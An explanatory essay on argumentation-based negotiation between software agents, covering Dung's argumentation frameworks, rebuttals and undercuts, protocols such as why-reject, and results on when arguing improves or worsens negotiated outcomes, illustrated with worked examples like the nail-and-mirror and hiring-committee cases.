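# Argumentation-Based Negotiation Between Software Agents: Attacks, Persuasion and Resource Allocation

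## What it means to negotiate by argument

Argumentation-based negotiation is a way for software agents to reach agreements by exchanging reasons as well as offers. A software agent is a program that acts on its own, such as in an online market or a factory's scheduling system, to pursue objectives its designers gave it. An offer is a proposed agreement, such as one console for $300. Most automated negotiators only exchange offers, but an arguing agent can also explain why it rejected an offer or give the other side a reason to accept one.

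*Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004), the main survey of the field, defines negotiation as an interaction in which agents with conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate try to agree on how to divide scarce resources. Resources include goods, services, time, money and anything else an agent needs in order to achieve something.

Even the simplest sale involves both conflict and a wish to cooperate. Suppose a seller would take no less than $280 for a console and a buyer would pay no more than $320. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. Both would rather trade at any price in between than walk away, so they have a reason to cooperate, but every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. If instead the seller wants at least $320 and the buyer will pay at most $280, haggling over the price won't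 produce a sale. An argument might, if it changes what one of them thinks the console is worth.

### Three families of methods

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each issue, such as price, delivery date or quality, is one dimension of the space. Each agent has a region it would accept and some way of rating the points inside it. The paper sorts methods into game-theoretic, heuristic and argumentation-based ones, and a good way to tell them apart is by what each assumes about those ratings.

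A game-theoretic method treats the bargaining as a game and looks for strategies that neither side would gain by abandoning. Each agent must be able to score every possible outcome before the negotiation starts, and the analysis usually assumes that the agents know the whole range of outcomes and have unlimited computing power. In the monotonic concession protocol, for example, both agents put forward a proposal in every round. If the proposals overlap, there is a deal. Otherwise, each agent either concedes something or repeats its proposal, and the talks fail if both repeat theirs. Under the Zeuthen strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes just enough to make the other agent the next one to concede. Two agents that follow this strategy provably reach a Pareto-optimal deal, meaning that no other deal would help one of them without hurting the other. However, as Jennings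 and colleagues note, an agent has an incentive to deviate at the very last step, and finding the best deal takes an exponential number of utility calculations per round.

Heuristic methods aim for good outcomes rather than optimal ones. The concession functions that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998 compute an agent's next offer from its deadline and the other side's behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between language-model agents, credits these functions as a direct inspiration.

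MiCRO is an even simpler rule, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends from two parties to several. A MiCRO agent ranks every possible offer by its own preferences. It proposes the next offer down the list if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has and the next offer is still better than no deal. Otherwise it repeats a random earlier offer. It doesn't model its opponent, and it needs only the ranking, not numerical scores. In 2023 this rule came second among fifteen entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, the field's regular tournament, and the several-party version beat the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO's inventors took its success as a sign that the tournament's problems may be too easy.

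Even MiCRO, though, needs its complete list before the first offer, and the list never changes. That assumption runs through both families. In the tournaments the usual way to write an agent's preferences is a weighted sum,

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₘeₘ(ωₘ),

where ω is an offer covering m issues, eⱼ scores the value that the offer gives to issue j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Each agent keeps its own formula private, and the formula stays fixed throughout the session.

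This is reasonable for some purchases, such as choosing between two phone contracts that differ only in the charge per minute. But Rahwan and colleagues list many ways in which an agent can fail to have such a formula. It may lack the information to compare two outcomes, or the time to process the information it has. It may have no settled view of an unfamiliar product. Or its formula may rest on a mistake. A car buyer who scores one brand highly because he falsely believes it is safer will bargain hard for a car that does not deliver the expected benefit. Argumentation-based methods allow for all this by letting the scores, the weights and the list of issues change during the negotiation.

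### What a reason adds to a bare "no"

The survey's running example is a trade-union dispute of the sort Katia Sycara modelled in the 1980s. Management's agent offers a modified pension plan, and the union's agent refuses. Knowing only that the union refused, management draws up a different pension plan. But the union refused because the offer did nothing to reduce working hours. If the union's agent had been able to explain this, management could have stopped redesigning pensions and started looking at workloads.

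Suppose management has prepared ten pension plans, none of which changes working hours. If the union answers the first with a bare "no", management still has nine plans to offer, all of which the union will reject. Saying "We won't accept any plan without shorter hours" rules out all ten at once. It also adds hours as a new dimension of the negotiation space, and the deal probably lies in that larger space. In terms of the weighted sum, the union put a large weight on an issue that management's offers did not contain.

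A counter-offer from the union, such as the same pension with a 36-hour week, would also have helped if the protocol let the union add an issue. Jennings and colleagues compare the two kinds of feedback. A counter-offer gives a specific deal that the sender would accept, but the recipient has to guess which of the changes mattered. A critique, such as "the price is fine but the delivery date is too late", identifies the problem directly and leaves the other side to find a solution.

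An agent can give reasons with an offer as well as with a refusal. In another of the survey's examples, an employee asks for a large raise and the manager says no. The employee then lists the year's achievements, and the manager agrees to the same figure. The argument changed which offers the manager would accept. In *On Argumentation-Based Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues (1998) also considered the opposite case, where an argument makes an otherwise acceptable offer unacceptable, and judged it highly unlikely in practice. That judgment seems hasty, given that the same paper counts threats as arguments.

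Agents may lie, so the recipient has to weigh each argument by how credible it finds the sender. Building and checking arguments also takes computation, and badly designed agents can repeat the same points forever. For these reasons, Jennings and colleagues, writing in 2001, long before language models, expected arguing agents to remain "a small, though important, class" of automated negotiators.

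### Messages, rules and a public record

Every system of this kind needs some shared machinery outside the agents. Rahwan and colleagues separate the communication language, which is a stock of message types such as *propose*, *accept* and *reject*, from the domain language, which describes whatever the agents are bargaining over. In a 1998 framework by Sierra and colleagues, the message

offer(a, b, Price = $200 ∧ Item = palm130, t₁)

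means that agent *a* offers agent *b* the item palm130 for $200 at time t₁. (The symbol ∧ means "and".) If *b* sends back a *reject* message with the same content, the content now describes a deal that *b* refuses. An offer can also have gaps. "Price = £10 ∧ Quality = high ∧ Penalty = ?" fixes the price and the quality and leaves the cancellation penalty for later.

Agents that argue need a more expressive domain language and a more expressive communication language. The domain language has to express beliefs, goals, preferences and plans, because reasons consist of these. The communication language needs messages for challenging and supporting claims. A general-purpose standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents has 22 message types but none for explicitly criticising an offer or requesting an argument, so designers of arguing agents tend to write their own.

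The protocol is the set of rules for who may send which of these messages at each point. After an offer, for example, the other agent might be free to accept, reject or criticise it, but not to ignore it and make a counter-offer. The protocol also covers who may join, when an agent may leave, what ends the session and whether anyone may repeat an offer that the other side has rejected. In some systems the protocol requires an agent to agree to a request if it cannot construct an argument against it.

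Protocols with many messages and rules are hard to analyse. One known problem is that a dialogue may never end. Amgoud and Parsons (2001) remove one cause of this by forbidding agents to repeat exactly the same message. Another problem is determining whether a given protocol is sure to end in agreement, which Wooldridge and Parsons (2000) proved is intractable for a communication language like the standard one above.

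Many systems also keep a public record of commitments, called a commitment store. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the idea in 1970 to track the claims that people make in a debate. Unlike a message in a transcript, an entry in a commitment store binds the agent that made it. An agent that asserts a claim may have to defend it when challenged, and if it withdraws the claim, the rules may require it to withdraw everything it deduced from that claim. Hamblin noted that the entries need not be what the speaker believes.

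The important commitments in a negotiation are promises to act, such as delivering a console on Friday. A framework for purchases by McBurney and colleagues (2003) gives agents both a soft message, *willing_to_sell*, which commits the seller to nothing, and a firm one, *agree_to_sell*. The soft message lets a seller reveal useful information without having to retract anything later. Rahwan and colleagues found very little work in 2004 on when an agent should be free to retract a firm promise about resources.

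Arguing also requires more processing inside the agent. An agent that only exchanges offers must read messages, evaluate and generate offers, and send messages. One that argues must also evaluate incoming arguments, update its beliefs or goals in response, generate its own arguments, and choose which to send. It also has reason to keep old offers, because a new argument can make an offer it rejected earlier seem acceptable.

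### Negotiation is not persuasion

Much of the theory of arguing agents comes from the study of debate, which differs from negotiation. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe drew up the standard classification of dialogues in 1995. Their table, reproduced in Walton and Macagno's *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (2007), lists six types: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue (quarrelling). The types differ in how the dialogue starts and what it is for. A persuasion dialogue starts from conflicting points of view and aims to resolve them, while a negotiation starts from conflicting interests and a need to cooperate, and aims for a deal. Prakken draws the same contrast in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*.

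The two types of dialogue also differ in what a party commits to by giving way. In a persuasion dialogue, the party commits to the truth of a claim, whereas in a negotiation it concedes goods or services in return for a comparable concession. A buyer who agrees to pay $310 for a console has to pay that amount but does not have to defend it as a fair price.

Real conversations move between types of dialogue. Walton and Macagno discuss a homeowner who wants foundations five feet deep for a new house and a builder who suggests two. The builder, who gave way on steel girders, asks for the shallower foundations in return. The owner refuses to trade safety for girders and asks about government standards and the earthquake risk. The negotiation pauses for information-seeking and can resume once the owner has the facts. Walton and Krabbe call it the fallacy of bargaining when one side turns a debate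 on the merits into a negotiation and the other side has not agreed to the change or hasn't noticed it.

In the design by Jennings and colleagues, agents that pass an argument leave the negotiation protocol and enter a separate protocol for argument. They resume the negotiation when the argument ends. Jennings and colleagues said that when an agent should make that switch was an open problem.

van Laar and Krabbe (2018) complicate the picture. They take a piano sale in which nobody gives a reason for anything. The salesman asks for seven thousand euros, the customer says six, and the salesman says six and a half, "and that's it". The customer agrees if he'll get the piano up to her apartment. Deal. On their reading each offer still contains an unspoken argument. The salesman's opening amounts to: if you accept, you get this piano for 7,000; you value it at 7,000 at least; so accepting is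 in your interest. When the customer refuses, she denies the second premise. They limit this reading to parties who are honestly trying to convince each other, which leaves out blackmail and trickery.

If they are right, all bargaining involves some argument, at least between people. But I don't think this erases the difference between the families of software.

A MiCRO agent that receives the salesman's offer has no message for disputing the hidden premise, and the offer cannot change the order of the agent's list.

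### Dung's theory of which arguments stand

Agents that exchange arguments and counterarguments need a way to decide which ones to accept. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied the theory that much later work builds on. For example, *ArgRE* (2026), a system whose agents negotiate requirements, uses it to resolve their conflicts.

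Dung's central idea is to ignore the content of arguments. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with each argument as a node and each attack as an arrow from attacker to target. An attack counts against its target only if the attacking argument is itself accepted, so the problem is to work out which arguments to accept.

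- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of the set attacks Y. An argument with no attackers therefore counts as defended by any set, including the empty one.
- An *acceptable set* is a conflict-free set that defends all its members. Dung's own term is "admissible".
- A *complete* set is an acceptable set that contains every argument it defends.
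- A *preferred* set is an acceptable set that is as large as possible, in that no bigger acceptable set contains it.
- The *grounded* set is the smallest complete set. In a finite framework there is a simple recipe for it: start with the empty set, add everything the current set defends, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

Take a chain of three arguments from a sale.

- P: "Buy this console for $300, because it plays the discs you own."
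- Q: "It can't play them, because the maker dropped the disc drive."
- R: "The maker dropped the drive only from the cheaper model, and this isn't it."

Q attacks P, and R attacks Q. The set {P} is conflict-free but not acceptable, because P does not counter Q's attack. {Q} fails in the same way against R. {R} is acceptable, since nothing attacks R, but it isn't complete, because R defends P by attacking Q and P is missing. {P, R} is both acceptable and complete. The procedure for building the grounded set also produces {P, R}, adding first R, which has no attackers, and then P, which R defends. So the case for buying stands, but only because R defends P.

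Two arguments can also attack each other. For example, a seller has one console left. Argument A is "Sell it to Ann, because she asked first", and argument B is "Sell it to Ben, because he paid a deposit." Each defends itself by attacking the other, so {A} and {B} are both acceptable, but they cannot be combined. Unlike in the chain, the empty set is complete here, because every argument has an attacker and the empty set attacks none of those attackers. The recipe for the grounded set therefore stops without adding any arguments.

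| | Chain: R attacks Q, Q attacks P | Pair: A and B attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (admissible) | ∅, {R}, {P, R} | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Complete | {P, R} | ∅, {A}, {B} |
| Preferred | {P, R} | {A}, {B} |
| Grounded | {P, R} | ∅ |

(∅ is the empty set.) Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred set and that every preferred set is complete. The choice between preferred and grounded sets depends on how cautious the agent is. A seller who acts on any preferred set may sell to Ann or to Ben, while one who acts only on the grounded set has no case for selling to either and needs another consideration, such as a higher price, to break the tie.

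Dung's opening example shows how a third argument breaks a tie in a dispute about a stalled negotiation. Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is to blame for the lack of talks. The first says they can't negotiate because the second speaker's government doesn't recognise his own (argument 1). The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise his either (argument 2). Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other, like A and B, so the grounded set is empty. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government (argument 3), which would justify withholding recognition and so attacks argument 2. Nothing attacks argument 3, so it enters the grounded set and defends argument 1, and the first speaker wins with {1, 3}.

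The graph does not show whether the charge of terrorism is true. The second speaker can counter the charge only by adding an argument 4 that attacks argument 3. If nothing attacks argument 4, the grounded set shrinks to {4}, and arguments 1 and 2 are deadlocked again.

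## Attacking an offer and the reasons behind it

A Dung graph represents every attack in the same way. Suppose a buyer turns down a console because she thinks it can't play her discs. The graph shows an arrow from her argument to the seller's, but not that she is disputing the seller's reason rather than the purchase itself. A negotiator needs to know the difference, because the seller can correct a mistake about the disc drive but could do little except wait or cut the price if the buyer had run out of money.

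Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, built this distinction into a design for negotiating agents. An argument in their system is a pair (φ, P), where φ is the conclusion and P, the grounds, is an ordered list of the steps leading to it. Each step is either something the agent already holds or an inference from earlier steps. The agent sends the complete proof, including its rules of inference, because a recipient that reasons by different rules might not be able to reconstruct it. There are two ways to attack such an argument:

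- An argument *rebuts* another if its conclusion attacks the other's conclusion.
- An argument *undercuts* another if its conclusion attacks a step in the other's grounds.

Take a ten-year-old console. "It's old, so it's cheap, so it's a good buy" is one argument. "It's old, so it has no warranty, so it isn't a good buy" rebuts it. "It's old, so collectors want it, so it isn't cheap" undercuts it, which leaves open whether the console is a good buy and only removes one reason for thinking so. (The conclusion is formally the last step of its own proof, so every rebuttal also fits the definition of an undercut. The interesting undercuts hit an earlier step.)

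In this system, agents conflict when they intend incompatible results, as when Carles intends to become prime minister and Simon intends that he won't. They also conflict when one agent intends to change what another believes, desires or intends. If Kate intends Simon to believe that God exists, her intention attacks his belief that God doesn't exist. Opposite beliefs alone don't create a conflict, so a buyer and a seller can disagree about the best console ever made and still trade.

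An agent decides how seriously to take an argument by sorting it into one of five classes, based on the counterarguments the agent itself could make.

| Class | Contents |
|---|---|
| A1 | Every argument the agent can build from what it holds |
| A2 | Arguments whose steps do not contradict each other |
| A3 | Arguments the agent cannot rebut |
| A4 | Arguments the agent cannot undercut |
| A5 | Arguments that rest on logic alone |

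Each class includes all the classes below it in the table. An agent accepts a proposal if the argument for it reaches A4 or A5. If the argument reaches only A2 or A3, the agents may still find another way to achieve what the sender wanted. If it reaches only A1, the agents need a completely new proposal.

The classes are private, so the same argument can be in A4 for its sender and in A2 for its recipient. Sorting also takes computation. In a simple logic of if-then rules, finding a rebuttal takes time proportional to the number of propositions in the language, and finding an undercut can take that long for every step of the argument. In full first-order logic, which can also express "all" and "some", the search may never end.

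### The picture, the mirror and the nail

Parsons and colleagues illustrate the system with two home-improvement agents that have only one nail between them. The first intends to hang a picture. It has the picture, a hammer, a screwdriver and a screw, and it knows that hanging a picture takes a hammer and a nail. The second intends to hang a mirror. It has the mirror and the nail, and the only method it knows also takes a hammer and a nail. The first agent knows another way to hang a mirror, with a screw and a screwdriver.

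The picture agent opens by asking for the nail and giving its reasons: it intends to hang a picture, hanging a picture takes a nail, the mirror agent has a nail, and if the mirror agent hands it over, the picture agent will have it. Before sending the argument, the picture agent looks for objections to it, finds none, and places it in A4.

The mirror agent finds an objection. It intends to hang a mirror, which requires a nail, and an agent that gives a nail away no longer has it, so it intends not to give the nail away. This is a rebuttal, since one agent intends the transfer and the other intends that it not happen. The mirror agent now places both arguments in A2 because each rebuts the other, so the classes can't rank one above the other. In the paper, the mirror agent prefers its own argument "by some utility analysis", which is left unspecified. It then sends back its argument, including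 the reasons.

Given those reasons, the picture agent can dispute the step "I need the nail", though it can't sensibly dispute that the other agent wants a mirror on the wall. It replies that it doesn't intend to hang a mirror, so it has no use for the screw and the screwdriver, and that agents in this world give away what they don't need when another agent asks. Since a screw and a screwdriver will hang a mirror, it concludes that the mirror agent does not need the nail.

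This undercut makes the deal possible. The mirror agent's planning rule applies only when it knows exactly one way to achieve an intention. The agent must then intend to have everything that method requires. Once it learns a second method, it can no longer derive the need for a nail, so it has no reason to refuse. It has no counterargument, so it gives up the nail and asks for the screw and the screwdriver. Another rebuttal, such as "but I want my picture up", would only have restated the conflict.

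The example depends on some generous assumptions. A rule called Trust makes each agent adopt any belief that another agent reports. If the picture agent had made up the screw method, the dialogue would have gone the same way and left the mirror agent with no nail and no way to hang its mirror. The picture agent can suggest the method only because of the particular rules that link its beliefs, desires and intentions, and it could not have done so under two other standard sets of rules. The paper also does not mention that the mirror agent's listed belongings don't include a hammer, so its original plan would not have worked anyway.

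Prakken (1998), in the lecture *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, made the more technical objection that the formalism does not capture how the original request for the nail should stand again once the refusal is defeated. An argument's class depends on whether the agent can build an attack on it, not on whether that attack survives. Parsons and colleagues do return the request to class A4, reasoning that the mirror agent can no longer build its refusal. But they also describe argument building as monotonic, meaning that an agent never loses an argument it could once build.

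Dung's theory handles this case easily. The request and the refusal attack each other, the screw argument attacks the refusal, and nothing attacks the screw argument. The graph has the same shape as the one for the dispute over the stalled peace talks, and its grounded set contains the screw argument and the request.

### Asking why an offer failed

The mirror agent volunteered its reason, but an agent that meets a flat refusal has to ask for one. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, van Veenen and Prakken set out rules for this by adding a message, *why-reject*, to an ordinary language of requests, offers, acceptances and rejections. The agent that refused must then either withdraw from the negotiation or publicly claim that the deal should not go ahead, and the claim starts a debate.

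In the debate, each side can challenge a claim, argue, concede or retract. A message is "in" if the other side has conceded it or if every attack on it is "out", and it is "out" if at least one attack on it is in. Each reply must be able to change the status of the opening claim, which keeps the debate on topic. The agents may return to bargaining only when no legal move remains in the debate. The rules refer only to messages and public commitments, not to agents' private beliefs, so an outside observer can check that both sides follow them.

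In the paper's example, Olga offers Paul a Peugeot for 10,000 and he rejects it. When she asks why, Paul says that a Peugeot is French and that he doesn't want a French car because French cars are unsafe. His evidence is a car magazine, *mycar*, whose writers are experts. Olga answers that *mycar* is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul concedes both points but replies that *mycar* has a very high reputation and that magazines with high reputations usually aren't biased. Olga asks him to back up the claim about its reputation. He can't, so he retracts his objection to French cars and then his claim about the Peugeot.

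Olga's remark about bias attacks the inference from what an expert says to what is true. It does not dispute that the magazine called French cars unsafe or that the magazine has expertise. Van Veenen and Prakken use "undercut" only for this kind of attack, which Parsons and colleagues mention but set aside.

The result of the debate limits the bargaining that follows, because every new offer must be consistent with both sides' remaining commitments. If Paul had successfully defended his objection, Olga could not have offered him another French car. She can now offer one, but not the same Peugeot at the same price, because the protocol forbids repeating an offer.

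Paul lost the debate because he couldn't vouch for a magazine. Nobody showed that French cars are safe, and no rule obliges him to accept the next one he is offered. He has lost his public reason for refusing, but his preference may not have changed.

van Veenen and Prakken also prove a result about efficiency. For any given deal, the largest number of negotiation moves that can precede it is never higher with these debates than without them, and it is sometimes lower, because a debate can only rule offers out. However, this count leaves out the moves in the debate itself. In their example without a debate, Paul buys an Audi on the seventh move. With the debate, the two of them have made eighteen moves and have not yet agreed on a car. The debate might not even end, since the other side can always challenge another premise.

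### From arguments to a ranking of offers

A protocol that covers only public messages can't show how an argument changes what Paul wants. Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis (2007), in *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation*, derived an agent's preferences from its arguments, so a new argument can reorder those preferences. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, used a close variant of the model to work out when arguing is beneficial.

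Both papers distinguish *epistemic arguments*, which support a belief and use only beliefs, from *practical arguments*, which support an offer or an action and use both beliefs and goals. Amgoud and Vesic borrow the example of a patient with colonic polyps. "You have polyps, and polyps may lead to cancer, so you may have cancer" is epistemic. "You may have cancer, and in that case surgery would save your life, so have the surgery" is practical, because it depends on the goal of staying alive. "Skip the surgery, because that avoids side effects" is also practical.

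Practical arguments for different offers attack each other, since the agent can choose only one offer. An epistemic argument can attack another epistemic argument, or a practical argument that relies on a belief it contradicts. But a practical argument can never attack an epistemic one, because that would be wishful thinking. Otherwise, a patient who dreads side effects could use that dread as evidence that their polyps are harmless.

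Arguments also differ in strength. In Amgoud and Vesic's version, an attack succeeds unless its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, and every epistemic argument is stronger than every practical one. If the patient cares more about survival than about side effects, the case for surgery is stronger than the case against it and defeats it. The agent then works out which arguments stand, for example by finding Dung's preferred sets, and sorts the offers into three tiers:

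1. accepted offers, which have a supporting argument in at least one preferred set
2. unsupported offers, for which the agent knows no argument at all
3. rejected offers, whose supporting arguments have all failed

The agent is indifferent between offers in the same tier. Amgoud and colleagues add a tier, just above the unsupported offers, for offers whose arguments are in some preferred sets but not others. Two rival offers fall into this tier, for instance, when the agent can't compare the arguments for them.

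In Amgoud and Vesic's main example, two professors want to hire a research assistant for a European project. Both rank Mary last, but Professor 1 prefers Carla to John and Professor 2 prefers John to Carla. Professor 1 suggests Carla, and Professor 2 holds out for John, who works on Professor 2's topic. Professor 1 replies that Carla has the better publication record and has recently done very interesting work on that topic. Professor 2, who didn't know this, agrees to hire her.

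The three tiers can reproduce Professor 2's change of mind. Suppose Professor 2 starts with a good argument for John, a weaker one for Mary and none for Carla. The argument for John defeats the one for Mary, so John is accepted, Carla is unsupported and Mary is rejected, which gives the stated order. The table shows how different messages from Professor 1 would change this order.

| What Professor 2 hears | Arguments that stand | New ranking |
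|---|---|---|
| Nothing | For John | John, then Carla, then Mary |
| A strong argument for Carla | For Carla | Carla, then John and Mary tied |
| A weak argument for Carla | For John | John, then Carla and Mary tied |
| "John has left your field" | That John has left; for Mary | Mary, then Carla, then John |
| "John has left your field" and a strong argument for Carla | That John has left; for Carla | Carla, then John and Mary tied |

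A weak argument for Carla can thus be worse than none, because it moves her from the unsupported tier down to the rejected one, alongside Mary. Undermining a rival candidate can also backfire. If Professor 1 only says that John has left the field, the argument for John is defeated, and the argument for Mary is accepted because nothing else defeats it. Professor 2 would then want to hire Mary, the candidate both professors originally liked least.

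Amgoud and Vesic prove that a new practical argument can make a rejected offer accepted only if it supports that offer. An epistemic argument can do this without supporting the offer, which is how Mary can end up ranked first even if no one argues for her. They also prove that exchanging offers without arguments never changes either agent's ranking.

The strengths of the arguments stay fixed. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, both agents know the same two arguments, one for each of two offers, but disagree about which is stronger. They exchange the arguments and the negotiation fails. In another example, one agent knows a fact that defeats the other's argument for its favourite offer. It states the fact, the other agent reverses its ranking of the offers, and they reach agreement at the next move. In this model, arguing helps when the agents have different information, but it can't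 settle a disagreement over which reasons matter more, because agents can't argue about the strength of an argument.

Three or four tiers are also too few for a complicated deal. A car with three colours, three prices and five delivery dates allows 45 offers, and a buyer will usually want to trade one issue off against another. Fossey, Mailly and Moraitis (2025), in *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation*, therefore have agents choose offers by numerical scores, such as weighted sums. The agents use practical and epistemic arguments to check that the chosen offer fits their beliefs, which may include ethical or legal rules, and to justify it to the other side. If an offer fails this check, the agent keeps it in reserve, because later arguments may make it acceptable.

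### Local, Pareto optimal and ideal solutions

If an agent's ranking of offers can change during the negotiation, a "good deal" can mean one that is good by the agent's current ranking or by the ranking it would have if it knew more. Amgoud and Vesic define a solution for each sense.

- A *local solution* is an offer that both agents accept at a given step of the dialogue.
- A *Pareto optimal solution* is an offer that is Pareto optimal by the agents' rankings at a given step.
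- An *ideal solution* is an offer that both agents would accept if each had all the arguments that either of them held at the start. Each agent still judges the arguments by its own standards of strength.

Every local solution is Pareto optimal, because nothing ranks above an accepted offer, but not every Pareto optimal offer is a local solution. Before the professors exchange reasons, hiring Carla and hiring John are both Pareto optimal, but neither is a local solution. After Professor 2 learns about Carla's work, hiring her becomes a local solution. It is also the ideal solution if neither professor is holding back information that would change the result.

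Amgoud and Vesic conclude that "argumentation can improve the quality of an outcome but never decrease it". The main theorem behind this conclusion states that for every ideal solution *o*, there is a dialogue with arguments in which *o* is a local solution at some step. In the proof, each agent tells the other every argument the other lacks. Both then hold all the arguments, and by definition both accept *o*. A companion theorem shows that if the agents begin with no accepted offer in common, no dialogue without arguments can make an ideal solution local, because offers alone never change a ranking.

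In one of the paper's examples, two agents negotiate over three offers. One ranks them 1, 3, 2 from best to worst, and the other ranks them 2, 1, 3. If they only trade offers and make concessions, they may well settle on offer 1, which is Pareto optimal under these rankings. But if they shared all their arguments, their rankings would become 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, making offer 1 the worst choice for both.

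Amgoud and Vesic reach the "never decrease" half of the conclusion by going through four cases, not by proving a theorem. The cases differ in whether a local solution exists at the start and whether an ideal one exists at all. The awkward case has a local solution but no ideal one, so bare offers can produce a deal while arguing may end without one. Amgoud and Vesic don't count this as a loss. They give the example of a house buyer who prefers a house because it has two bathrooms but would change her mind if she knew how much energy it used. They reason that it is better for her to walk away than to buy a house she would reject if she knew the facts. That is a sensible standard for the buyer, but someone who judges a marketplace by completed sales would say that arguing had made the outcome worse.

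### A dialogue that stops too soon

Even by the standard of full information, arguing can lead to a worse result. Suppose Professor 1 proposes Carla as before. Professor 2 prefers John because of his topic and adds that Carla has accepted a job in Lisbon, but doesn't mention that she has since turned it down. Professor 1 has heard nothing about Lisbon and so can't counter the news, which defeats the argument for Carla and leaves the argument for John standing. Professor 1 agrees to John, who is a local solution because both professors accept him, and the conversation ends.

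If the two professors pooled everything they know, Carla's refusal of the job would defeat the claim that she is going to Lisbon, and the argument for hiring her would stand again. Both professors consider that argument stronger than the one for John, so Carla is the ideal solution, but they have hired John. Even Professor 2, who misled a colleague, has lost out, because the conversation ended before Professor 1 could describe Carla's recent work. If they had traded only names and Professor 2 had given way, they would have hired Carla.

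This example does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some dialogue reaches Carla. The dialogue in which both professors tell each other everything does so, and the theorem doesn't cover how any other dialogue ends. Amgoud and Vesic write in their introduction that "our results are true under any protocol and using any strategy". That is correct for a statement about which dialogues exist, but not for the broader claim that arguing never makes an outcome worse, and they later add the condition that the protocol must be efficient.

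The definition of a dialogue does not require agents to be sincere. An agent may send any argument that either agent holds, even one it knows to be defeated, so Professor 2's half-truth is a legal move. The model does not let agents invent arguments, because at least one of them must hold any argument that is sent. If it did, the proof would fail. Professor 2 could make up a job in Lisbon, Professor 1 might be unable to refute it, and then even a complete exchange of arguments would miss Carla.

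A rule that agents may send only arguments they themselves accept would block the half-truth, but it would not guarantee the ideal solution. Suppose Professor 2 knows that on Monday Carla turned down the job in Lisbon, but has also seen a letter from Tuesday in which she seems to accept it. Professor 2 sincerely believes that she is going to Lisbon and says so, without mentioning the letter. Professor 1 knows that the letter came from a different applicant called Carla, but has no occasion to say so. They hire John, although neither has lied. The pool of arguments still favours Carla, because the mix-up over names defeats the letter and Monday's refusal still stands.

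The proof also requires the agents to recognise the same attacks. Suppose Professor 1 thinks that accepting a job is binding, so that a later refusal changes nothing. Then news of the refusal does not attack the Lisbon argument in Professor 1's graph, although it does in Professor 2's. The professors can tell each other everything and still disagree about whether Carla is available. Amgoud and Vesic exclude this by giving both agents the same attack relation. They also assume that both agents know the same offers, that an agent always adds a new argument it receives to its stock, and that it never combines that argument with what it already knew to build another.

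A protocol can give some protection. Under the rules of Amgoud and colleagues, an agent that sends an attack without an offer must aim it at an argument the other side has already stated. Professor 2 could not have brought up Lisbon before Professor 1 had made the case for Carla, and that case would have persuaded Professor 2 to accept her. They prove that every dialogue under this protocol ends, and that if some offer is acceptable to both agents at some step, the outcome is such an offer. They call such an offer "optimal", but they mean optimal under the agents' rankings at that step, which the later paper calls a local solution. The protocol also ends the dialogue as soon as both agents have named the same offer, even if one of them has more to say.

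*Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, by Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), supplies terms for what happened to the argument for Carla. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and it is credible while its strength is at or above a chosen threshold. An argument is *safe* if it is credible at every step of a dialogue and *live* if it is credible at the end. It *oscillates* if it crosses the threshold along the way. Under the rule that the paper uses in its examples, an argument with a single attacker has the strength

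σ = τ(1 − σₐ),

where τ is its initial strength and σₐ is the attacker's current strength. Say the argument for Carla starts at 0.8, and the Lisbon argument and the news of her refusal both start at 0.9. When Professor 2 mentions Lisbon, the argument for Carla drops to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If Professor 2 then mentions the refusal, the Lisbon argument falls to 0.09 and the argument for Carla recovers to 0.8 × 0.91 ≈ 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the argument for Carla is live over the whole exchange but not safe, and the professors stopped while it was at 0.08.

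Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe argument is always live and never oscillates. They can guarantee the reverse, that a live argument has been safe all along, only in special cases. One is a dialogue with a single step. For a broad family of strength rules, another is a dialogue in which no new argument attacks or supports an earlier one, but few negotiations meet that condition.

An agent could instead check, before it settles, whether new arguments might still change the outcome. The 2020 paper *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* applies this idea to negotiation. An argument's status is stable if no further argument can change it. If an agent finds that the argument for its favourite offer can no longer succeed, it can move straight to its second choice, which saves rounds and may get it a better deal. The same check would have shown Professor 1 that it was too early to give up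 on Carla, since news of a refusal could still revive the argument for her. But to run the check, Professor 1 would have needed a list of the arguments that might still come up, including one about a job offer that Professor 1 had only just heard of.

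## Threats, rewards and appeals

A *persuasive argument* is a threat, a promise of reward or an appeal that an agent sends to get an offer accepted. It doesn't have to refute anything. Professor 2 agreed to hire Carla after learning about her recent work, but if Professor 1 had known nothing new about Carla, an offer to take over some of Professor 2's teaching might have had the same effect. That offer would have made agreeing to Carla more attractive without refuting the case for John.

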